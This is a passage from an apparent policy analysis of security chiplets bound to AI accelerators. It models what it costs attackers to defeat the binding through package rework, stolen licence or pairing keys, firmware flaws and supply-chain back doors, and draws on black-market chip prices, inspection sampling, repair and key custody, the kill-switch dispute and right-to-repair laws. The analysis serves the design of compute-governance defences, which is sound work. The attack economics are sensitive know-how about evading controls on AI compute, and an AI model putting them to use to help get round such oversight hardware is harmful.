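| Accelerators lost in failed attempts | $1,579 | $12,857 |
| Work, including failed attempts | $526 | $2,857 |
| Share of the development cost | $526 | $7,143 |
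| **Cost per working accelerator** | **about $32,600** | **about $52,900** |

The hard attack costs about $20,200 more per working accelerator, and ruined accelerators account for $11,300 of that. The extra work accounts for only $2,300, even though the attacker spends four times as much on work in each attempt. A designer can therefore raise the cost of the attack much more by making it fail more often than by making each attempt slower or more laborious. If the success rate fell from 70% to 30%, the cost per working accelerator would rise from $52,900 to about $123,000. Raising the cost of work from $2,000 to $10,000 per attempt would bring it to only $64,300.

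This assumes that a failed attempt destroys the accelerator's whole value. An attacker who could recover $5,000 of parts from each failure would save about $2,100 per working accelerator in the hard case. If a failed attempt left the accelerator unharmed, as a failed voltage glitch often would, the attacker could try again on the same accelerator and avoid most of the cost of failure.

### More accelerators, lower cost

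The development cost matters most to an attacker who wants only a few accelerators.

| Accelerators attempted | Easy attack | Hard attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $37,400 | $117,100 |
| 10,000 | $32,600 | $52,900 |
| 100,000 | $32,200 | $46,400 |
| 1,000,000 | $32,100 | $45,800 |

In the hard case, ruined accelerators cost the attacker more than development once the attack has been attempted on more than about 5,600 accelerators. Beyond 100,000 attempts, the cost per working accelerator hardly falls because the attacker still loses three accelerators in every ten.

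Makers can force an attacker to spread the development cost over fewer accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of accelerator designs, so that an attack on one leaves the others secure. If the 10,000 accelerators came in four designs, and each needed its own $50 million of research, the hard attack would cost about $74,300 per working accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues also note that new generations force attackers to start again if the maker fixes the old weaknesses. But separate designs cost the maker money, and a weakness in a part they all share would leave them all open to the same attack.

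### What repair shops charge

The best evidence on labour costs comes from Chinese workshops that repair Nvidia accelerators covered by US export bans. BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies did this work. One charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per accelerator, depending on the fault. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the original selling price.

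Judging by these prices, $500 is probably too low for a one-off board repair, although a workshop doing thousands of them might reach it. Even at $2,800 per repair, the easy attack would cost about $35,100 per working accelerator, only 17% more than the accelerator itself.

The necessary skills also seem easy to find. The company with the published price range had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and started on AI accelerators in late 2024. By July 2025 it had a test room with space for 256 servers. At the 500 repairs a month mentioned earlier, it would take 20 months to process 10,000 accelerators, which is a large part of their useful life, but an attacker could shorten this by hiring several workshops.

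BNN Bloomberg doesn't describe anyone replacing a die inside a package, so we have no price for this harder attack. Shilov, in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, thinks the shops can probably resolder a whole GPU package, but he describes cracked dies and interposers that have come apart as unrepairable. He inferred this from the reported services, but it fits the evidence on rework in the previous section. The $2,000 for package-level work is therefore a guess, and a success rate of 70% may be too high.

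### The price of unrestricted compute

An attack pays only if an unrestricted accelerator is worth more than the attack costs. In the hard case, unrestricted accelerators would have to sell for more than $52,900, about 1.8 times the price of restricted ones. In the easy case, a 9% premium would be enough.

The black market created by export controls shows how large the premium can become. In July 2025, TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* reported Chinese black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100. At those prices, the hard attack on a $30,000 accelerator would at best have broken even.

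Prices have since risen sharply. The factory price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators is about $550,000, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, a Chinese magazine report on the grey market. That is $68,750 per accelerator, including its share of the server. With this value for V and the other inputs unchanged, the easy attack costs about $73,400 per working accelerator and the hard one about $108,200. The cost of lost accelerators is now three-quarters of what the hard attack adds to the purchase price.

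The magazine reports that sellers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for a server in April 2026 and more than 17 million by 10 October. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gives prices of up to $3.4 million in late November. A week later, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relayed a South China Morning Post figure of $3 million. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate implied elsewhere in the magazine's report. It also shows the success rate at which the hard attack would break even, which is

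y = (V + c + F/N) / price of an unrestricted accelerator

| Date in 2026 | Asking price per B300 in China | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | $103,000–131,000 | 58–74% |
| September | Over $280,000 | 27% |
| 10 October | Over $317,000 | 24% |
| 26 November | Up to $425,000 | 18% |
| 3 December | $375,000 | 20% |

In April, an attacker who succeeded 70% of the time might have lost money. By December, an attacker could have ruined almost four out of five accelerators and still broken even. The binding would have been equally hard to defeat on both dates, so an attack that looks too expensive when a maker designs the binding may be affordable by the time someone tries it.

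These are asking prices, and the accelerators may have sold for less. The magazine describes a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal, and 方 reports that Shenzhen resellers had none in stock. Buyers would also probably pay less for an accelerator that someone had taken apart. An attacker in China would first have to smuggle in the restricted accelerators. If that brought their cost to $150,000 each, the break-even success rate in December would be about 42%.

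Governance can raise the price of unrestricted compute by making older accelerators without a security chiplet more valuable. Something similar happened in China after a crackdown on smuggling, when the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 (James, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, June 2026).

Renting can be cheaper than attacking where unrestricted accelerators are available. 方 gives a US rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November, down from $7.72 in October. At that price, the $108,200 cost of the hard attack would rent one continuously for about 21 months, including electricity. An owner who needed 10,000 accelerators for a three-month training run would spend less by renting them.

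Regulators can close this route, but doing so changes prices in several places. In November the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. This made unrestricted compute scarcer for those companies, and B300 rental prices in China rose by almost 10%, according to 方. It also increased the supply for other customers. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers elsewhere began offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers.

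### When one secret opens every accelerator

A class break, such as a stolen key, makes most of the formula irrelevant, because c falls almost to zero and y rises almost to one. The cost per working accelerator becomes

V + F/N

If obtaining the secret cost $50 million, as much as the hard attack's whole research programme, the cost per accelerator would be $35,000 for 10,000 accelerators and $30,050 for a million. Stronger underfill, finer joints and buried wiring would not raise these costs, because nobody would need to open a package.

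A leaked licence-signing key has this effect directly, because the genuine chiplet, still in place, would accept forged licences and tell the compute dies to run. Petrie treats the theft of such a key as a complete bypass of the off-switch. The leaked firmware image described earlier would be as useful to an attacker if the handshake were only in firmware. Withdrawing the image in a later update wouldn't help much, because the owner could refuse the update.

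An attacker with a leaked master key for the pairing can imitate every chiplet, but the imitation's messages still have to reach the compute die. If the die accepts these messages through a connection outside the package, software can send them and c is close to zero. Otherwise the attacker still has to connect a device to the right wires, but no longer needs to extract a key or keep the original chiplet working.

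Petrie suggests using a different authorisation key for each batch of accelerators, which limits N for any one theft. If stealing a key costs $50 million, the theft adds $5,000 to the cost of each accelerator in a batch of 10,000, but $50,000 in a batch of 1,000. This works only if each key has to be stolen separately. If the authority keeps all the keys in one vault, a thief who breaks into it can take them all for the cost of one theft.

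An attacker normally chooses the cheapest method, so doubling the cost of removing a chiplet doesn't help if someone can buy a firmware flaw for a few million dollars. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that want to evade domestic rules to look for such flaws or pay for information about them. A company could also plausibly deny exploiting a flaw, but would find it hard to explain a missing chiplet.

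### A clandestine billion-dollar project

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project outside government, with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. His design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more accelerators. The table shows how many working accelerators such a project could obtain if it spent its whole budget on buying and modifying them. The class break again costs $50 million.

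| | At $30,000 each | At $68,750 each (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| No binding | 33,300 | 14,500 |
| Easy attack | 31,000 | 13,600 |
| Hard attack | 20,800 | 9,400 |
| Class break | 31,700 | 13,800 |

The hard attack reduces the number of working accelerators by more than a third, but with the cheaper accelerators the project still has twice Petrie's threshold of 10,000. To keep the project below that threshold at the same price, the binding would have to limit the attack's success rate to about 34%. With B300s, a 70% success rate leaves the project slightly short of the threshold. The project would also have to pay for electricity, buildings and secrecy, so the real numbers would be lower in every row.

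Petrie calls a nation state the "ambitious" threat model. A state could openly unlock accelerators it holds, and it might have helped to design or manufacture them. It might also know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. It therefore has more money than the clandestine project and a better chance of finding a class break.

### Ansari's three tiers

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers and sets the standard for protection by tier. Commercial companies, in the lowest tier, would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their workloads. Well-resourced groups outside government, operating where the law is permissive, could also use voltage glitches and read secrets from a chip's power consumption. Ansari argues that for these two tiers, circumvention only needs to cost more than compliance. Nation states, in the highest tier, have laboratories that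 can edit finished circuits, and the aim for this tier is to make tampering detectable.

In the model, the easy attack adds about $2,600 to the cost of each accelerator. Complying with a scheme that made accelerators 5% more expensive, the overhead Petrie and Aarne think developers might tolerate under regulation, would cost $1,500. On this rough comparison, a company that could get a licence would have little reason to attack. But a company that wants to do something no licence permits would have to give up the project to comply, and it may be willing to pay far more than $2,600 to avoid that.

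Editing or probing thousands of chips individually may be economically plausible at late-2026 prices, though Ansari considers it implausible even for a state. With B300s at $375,000, a 70% success rate and the same development budget, an attacker could put almost $190,000 of work into each accelerator and still break even. That would pay for several months of a specialist's time.

A shortage of instruments and trained people is a more convincing limit than money. If each accelerator occupied one circuit-editing machine for a week, modifying 10,000 in a year would take about 190 machines running continuously. Petrie adds that advanced chips have features smaller than most common machines of this type can resolve. O'Gara and colleagues warn, however, that these instruments are becoming cheaper and that chip factories need similar ones to find faults. A state with a large semiconductor industry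 already has some of the equipment and the people who use it.

Ansari is more worried that a state would compromise the supply chain, for example by inserting a back door at the foundry or packaging plant. The back door would then be in every accelerator from that production run. In the cost model this is another class break, and the package's physical strength would not affect it.

### Inspection against a secret attack

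The formula leaves out the cost of being caught, which can be much larger than the cost of the work. Suppose an owner with 100,000 accelerators secretly attempts the hard attack on 10,000 of them. An inspector picks 30 at random from the full list. If the inspector can recognise every attempt, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If discovery led to a $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty would be about $137,000 for each of the 7,000 working accelerators, more than twice the cost of the attack itself. Ansari suggests cutting samples open for examination if necessary. In this example, that would destroy $900,000 worth of accelerators, a small loss for a fleet worth $3 billion.

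This is a strong case for tamper evidence, which O'Gara and colleagues define as letting an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply without necessarily preventing it. Tamper evidence is also easier to achieve than preventing every attack, especially when the attacker is a state. A low success rate also helps the inspector, because the owner in this example has 3,000 ruined accelerators to explain, and replacing them would create orders that don't match the register.

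Random inspection is much less likely to catch small evasions. With only 100 modified accelerators in the fleet, the same 30 samples would find one about 3% of the time. This matters little if the rule concerns large training runs, which need more than 100 accelerators. The method also requires a complete register, samples chosen by the inspector, and access to every site. It can miss a class break entirely if forged licences leave no physical trace. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as power consumption that doesn't match the reported work.

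Petrie and Aarne support deterrence by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder through impromptu inspections, despite imperfect verification. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. Ansari's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency better suits a scheme that depends on inspection, because the agency's inspectors regularly visit nuclear sites and check inventories.

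### Prevention where nobody can inspect

Smuggled accelerators are outside any inspection scheme. A Shenzhen vendor quoted by Stan says he also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, and those buyers are unlikely to present chips with intact seals for inspection. If a governance scheme is meant to make smuggled accelerators useless, the hardware itself must prevent them from running.

The same applies to a state that openly leaves a treaty, and the attack is even more worthwhile in that case. Suppose the state holds 100,000 accelerators when the other parties stop issuing licences. The accelerators are then worth little to it unless it can unlock them, so V is close to zero. The hard attack would cost $250 million and return 70,000 to service, at about $3,600 each. Even if the state could find a seller, buying 70,000 new ones at $30,000 each would cost $2.1 billion.

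No plausible labour cost would deter a state in that position, but the binding could delay it. The state would have to develop the attack, unless it had already done so in secret, and then carry it out 100,000 times. Twenty workshops that each processed 500 accelerators a month would need ten months. The binding would also permanently reduce the number of accelerators the state could use. It would lose 30,000 at a 70% success rate and 90,000 at 10%, however much it spent.

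## Yield, repair and control of the pairing keys

Binding also disables some honest owners' accelerators. A security chiplet can fail like any other part. In an unbound accelerator, the compute dies would keep working, but permanently paired dies stop for good because their fuses identify a chiplet that no longer responds, and most repair shops can't replace a die inside a finished package.

### What a dead chiplet costs

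Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, and 0.1% of the security chiplets fail each year. The owner loses 100 accelerators a year, worth

100,000 × 0.001 × $30,000 = $3 million

That is 0.1% of the fleet's $3 billion price. For B300s at $68,750 each, the annual loss would be about $6.9 million.

The 0.1% is a guess, because nobody has yet run a governance chiplet for years in a data centre. The closest published figures come from large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators. It classifies 419 as unexpected and attributes about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Seventeen of the unexpected interruptions came from the GPU System Processor, a small control processor that is more like a security chiplet than the GPU's arithmetic circuits are. That is about 0.7% per accelerator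 per year. If every such fault meant a dead chiplet, the owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 720 a year, worth $21.5 million.

The true figure would be lower, since many interruptions leave the hardware usable. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. That range is too wide to estimate the number of dead parts from interruptions with any precision. Permanent faults are still fairly common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many faults needing repair by the vendor.

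Dead chiplets would barely slow a training run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta sees a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day. A hundred dead chiplets a year would add one failure about every four days. The owner's loss would be almost entirely the price of the hardware.

A fault shared by all the chiplets is a bigger worry than individual failures. If a bad firmware update or an ageing defect had a 1% chance each year of disabling every chiplet in the fleet, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, ten times the loss from individual failures. A maker can reduce this risk by installing updates on a few accelerators first and by keeping a recovery program in the chiplet's ROM.

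### Final test and returned accelerators

The factory pairs the dies only after final test, mainly because engineers need access to the test functions to find out why a package failed. Waiting also avoids tying good dies to bad packages. If 2% of 100,000 packages failed, and each had eight compute dies, earlier pairing would tie up 16,000 compute dies, most of them good. However, few factories could recover those dies anyway once the underfill has set.

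After pairing, the factory must start each package once to confirm that the two dies accept each other. Any package that fails this test is a total loss. If writing the fuses went wrong in one package in 10,000, the maker would lose ten packages in 100,000, worth $300,000 at the selling price.

Returned accelerators are harder to diagnose because their test functions are off. If the security chiplet still works, engineers can start the compute dies and rerun the job that failed. If it doesn't, the compute dies can run only their built-in self-tests, which may miss a fault that appears only under a real workload. A debugging mode would also help attackers, so the maker probably has to either cut the package open or leave some faults unexplained.

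An owner could report a working accelerator as dead to take it off the register, so an inspector should ask for the package itself, and the maker should record the destruction of any package returned to it. Sending all repairs to one company may also lengthen the wait. At the cluster described in *SIGMA* (2025), outside servicing schedules for the accelerators were already the main limit on how quickly operators could repair a node.

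### Spare chiplets and voting

A maker could put a second security chiplet in the package and write both chiplets' hashes into the compute dies. It could also fit three and require some or all of them to agree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority vote. They propose this mainly to protect against back doors, but it also lets the accelerator survive the loss of one processor.

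The table compares these arrangements over five years, with 0.1% of chiplets failing each year. The last two columns give an attacker's chance of extracting enough keys to control one accelerator if each attempt on a chiplet succeeds 70% or 30% of the time, respectively. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that a botched attempt ruins only the chiplet.

| Arrangement | Accelerators lost per 100,000 | Attack succeeds (70% per chiplet) | Attack succeeds (30% per chiplet) |
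|---|---|---|---|
| One chiplet | 500 | 70% | 30% |
| Two, either is enough | 2.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Three, two must agree | 7.4 | 78% | 22% |
| Three, all must agree | 1,490 | 34% | 3% |

A spare almost eliminates the losses, but it gives the attacker a second try. In the previous section's hard attack, a second try would raise the success rate from 70% to 91% and cut the cost per working accelerator from $52,900 to about $41,300, including the cost of the second attempts. Majority voting makes the attack harder only if each attempt succeeds less than half the time. Against a more skilled attacker, it is slightly worse than a single chiplet, because the attacker needs only two successes in three attempts.

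A spare also lets the owner choose when to switch, because the compute dies can't distinguish a dead chiplet from one that the owner has disconnected. In a package with eight compute dies, an owner might run four under each chiplet, and each chiplet would then count only half the work. To prevent this, switching to the spare should burn a fuse in every compute die, permanently retiring the first chiplet. The spare would also need a current copy of the usage count.

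Extra chiplets also create opportunities for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that buying from several manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor disrupts the accelerator. If all three chiplets must agree, any one of them can stop the work. A majority rule prevents that unless the compromised chiplet can disturb wiring or power that the others share.

The simplest remedy is for the maker to replace the whole accelerator. If 100 in every 100,000 failed each year, a warranty would cost about $30 per accelerator per year, or 0.5% of the price over five years. This is below the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally tolerate. For accelerators inside a sealed enclosure, they suggest installing more accelerators than the owner needs, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. That is easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where every accelerator connects to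 central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where a failed device interferes with the routes between others. Neither remedy requires a compute die to trust anything new.

### Why re-pairing is the riskiest remedy

Authorised re-pairing would let a compute die accept a different chiplet after the first one failed. It would save a limited number of accelerators, because someone would still have to install the new chiplet. It would mainly help if the security function were on a plug-in board module, or if the original chiplet still worked but had lost its key and could generate another.

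With spares or voting, an attacker still has to open each package individually. Re-pairing, however, requires a command that makes a compute die accept a security chiplet it was not originally paired with. Anyone who stole the authority to issue that command could pair every compute die of that design with an imitation chiplet, which would be a class break. Re-pairing would also require the factory to leave some fuse slots unlocked for the accelerator's whole life.

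A maker that offered re-pairing anyway could limit the damage. Each authorisation should name the compute die, its old security chiplet and its new one, and include a fresh nonce from the die, so that the authorisation works only once and on only one die. The die should revoke its old pairing before accepting the new chiplet. Otherwise an owner could falsely report a failure and end up with two chiplets that work with the same die.

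Several parties should have to sign. Petrie and Aarne describe a suitable procedure for firmware updates. The device hashes the update, checks each signature against a list of authorised signers, and ignores repeat signatures from the same signer. It accepts the update once *k* of the *n* signers have approved it. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of having its key stolen during the accelerator's life, and a separate 5% chance of losing it.

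| Signatures required | Thieves can authorise a re-pairing | Nobody can authorise one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes it more likely that a lost key will block every repair. The figures also assume that the signers' security fails independently. If five signers kept their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw could compromise all five keys.

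A shared log would expose large-scale abuse. If 100 failures are expected a year, the number of re-pairings would rarely exceed about 130 by chance, so a thousand would stand out, but twenty false claims would not. The log is useful only if it is complete. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is itself proof that a party signed something, but proving that the party did *not* sign something probably requires evidence from every device that holds its key. Each security module could therefore count its signatures, and inspectors could compare the count with the log.

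Limiting the number of fuse slots helps less. A die with one spare slot can be re-paired only once, which stops an owner from making repeated claims for the same accelerator. But a thief with the signing keys needs to re-pair each die only once. Using separate keys for each batch, as for licences, would help more. Even with all these precautions, re-pairing could save the example owner at most $3 million a year on a $3 billion fleet. A warranty gives honest owners almost the same benefit without creating a re-pairing command.

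### Who should hold the keys

If the factory locks the pairing records and the dies accept no re-pairing command, whoever paired the dies has no power over the accelerators afterwards, but the holder of the licensing keys can stop the accelerators at any time by refusing to renew their licenses. Pairing contributes to that power only by preventing the owner from removing or replacing the security chiplet to avoid the licensing.

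The accelerator's designer is the obvious party to control the pairing, because it already signs the firmware and so could already sabotage its own products. But it is subject to its home government's orders, which matters to foreign buyers. The packaging house has to operate the equipment, but it need not decide which dies are genuine. The designer and outside inspectors can each keep a copy of the packaging house's log.

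A regulator has the best claim to the licensing keys under domestic law. Under a treaty, several states could share them. If three of five states had to approve each action, no state could unlock or disable accelerators alone, but any three could block every renewal. Sharing the keys would not prevent sabotage during joint design work. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping with the design could plant a weakness, such as an enclosure that fails under a particular laser attack. A state might also hide a function that shuts accelerators down on a signal, or one that introduces occasional errors, which they compare to the Stuxnet sabotage operation.

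Losing the licensing keys could be as serious as having them stolen. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, accelerators that depend on licences would stop working permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives an attacker another copy to steal.

Petrie and Aarne discuss giving owners some protection from a hostile licensor through a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. The minimum must be low enough that the licences still have force, but high enough to be worth having. A security flaw in that fallback mode would also be impossible to fix without the owners' cooperation. To prevent leaks, they suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a one-way link. This would not work with Petrie's off-switches as designed, because the off-switches must first send out a nonce.

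### The dispute over kill switches

Buyers' fear of remote disablement became a diplomatic matter in the summer of 2025. After the US lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 accelerator, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the regulators were concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. A paired chiplet that needed licences from a US authority would worry a Chinese buyer much more than tracking would.

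Nvidia denied that its GPUs have any such functions and argued that nobody should add them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in English and Chinese in August 2025, chief security officer David Reber Jr. points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems use the company's GPUs. He calls a built-in kill switch a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and a gift to hackers. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government access to its keys and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He accepts features such as remote wiping on phones because they are optional and the user controls them.

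Reber's objection to designs in which a single weak point can shut down a system applies directly to binding, because a lone paired chiplet is such a point, as is a licensing key held by one agency. His objection to secret back doors is less relevant to a published design that the buyer knows about and outsiders can inspect. The main disagreement is over consent, since Reber wants the user to control every security feature, but a governance chiplet is useful only if the user can't turn it off.

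Petrie argues for an off-switch that stops accelerators unless someone keeps authorising them, so that their use can be restricted quickly if a dangerous AI development makes that necessary. He accepts that guarding data centres is the most straightforward way to control accelerators, but expects many to end up in places with little oversight because of commercial and strategic pressure, where they could be stolen or diverted. He wants continued authorisation because an "off" signal might never reach an accelerator in a shielded building with no internet connection.

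The Chip Security Act mainly concerns chip location, but it has revived the dispute. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, although the clause it quotes only avoids requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that officials would have to assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

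Nvidia has moved further on tracking than on disablement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia saw both as threats to overseas customers' trust, and so to its market share. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres that could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). At the end of November 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reported that Nvidia was extending its tracking and its limits on foreign sales.

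### Error 53 and the right to repair

Apple faced a customer backlash when a paired part disabled some of its phones. After a software update, some iPhone 6 phones with fingerprint sensors from independent repair shops showed "Error 53" and would not start. In February 2016 Apple apologised, explained that the check was meant as a factory test, and released software that revived the phones with fingerprint reading turned off. An Australian court later fined it A$9 million for misleading customers about their right to a remedy after outside repairs.

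A bound compute die would be designed to stop working when a paired part is replaced, as those phones did by mistake. Apple could undo the damage with an update because the check was in software. Binding requires the check to be in a boot ROM, so the die's maker could not fix it that way.

Oregon has since restricted parts pairing, which *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines as using software to identify components by a unique identifier. For products first made and sold after 1 January 2025, manufacturers may not use it to block a working replacement part, reduce performance, or show misleading warnings that the owner can't dismiss. Penalties can reach $1,000 a day, but according to a summary from the Oregon Legislative Assembly, the attorney general can only enforce the law against violations from 1 July 2027 onwards.

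Oregon's law doesn't apply to data-centre accelerators, because it covers equipment that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes and excludes products never sold to consumers at retail. It could apply to a gaming card with a paired security chiplet. The law makes an exception for anti-theft and privacy measures that the owner sets, but that would not obviously cover a chiplet meant to restrict the owner.

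Colorado's law is broader. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment* (2024), says the ban applies to digital electronic equipment first made and sold or used in the state after 1 January 2026, unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include motor vehicles, games consoles and certain safety and security equipment, but the summary lists none for data centres. iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections*, written by repair advocates, confirms that the law covers data-centre servers. The law still allows pairing for standalone biometric parts used for authentication, so pairing a sensor like Apple's would probably be legal.

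In 2026, some Colorado legislators tried to exempt computing equipment intended for critical infrastructure from the state's right-to-repair law. *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) passed the Senate by 22 votes to 13, but a House committee rejected it on 27 April. According to the Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails*, one sponsor argued that hostile groups could use repair instructions to reverse-engineer vital systems. A retired repairman replied that power plants and shops buy the same servers, so the exemption would stop a school from repairing its own.

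A maker that sold bound accelerators in Colorado could therefore face a legal challenge, though a court would have to decide whether a die inside a package counts as a replacement part. The risk is greater for a security function on a board module, which an ordinary technician can replace. A federal law requiring the pairing would override the state's ban, but the Chip Security Act wouldn't require it. A maker that adopted binding voluntarily would still be subject to the ban.
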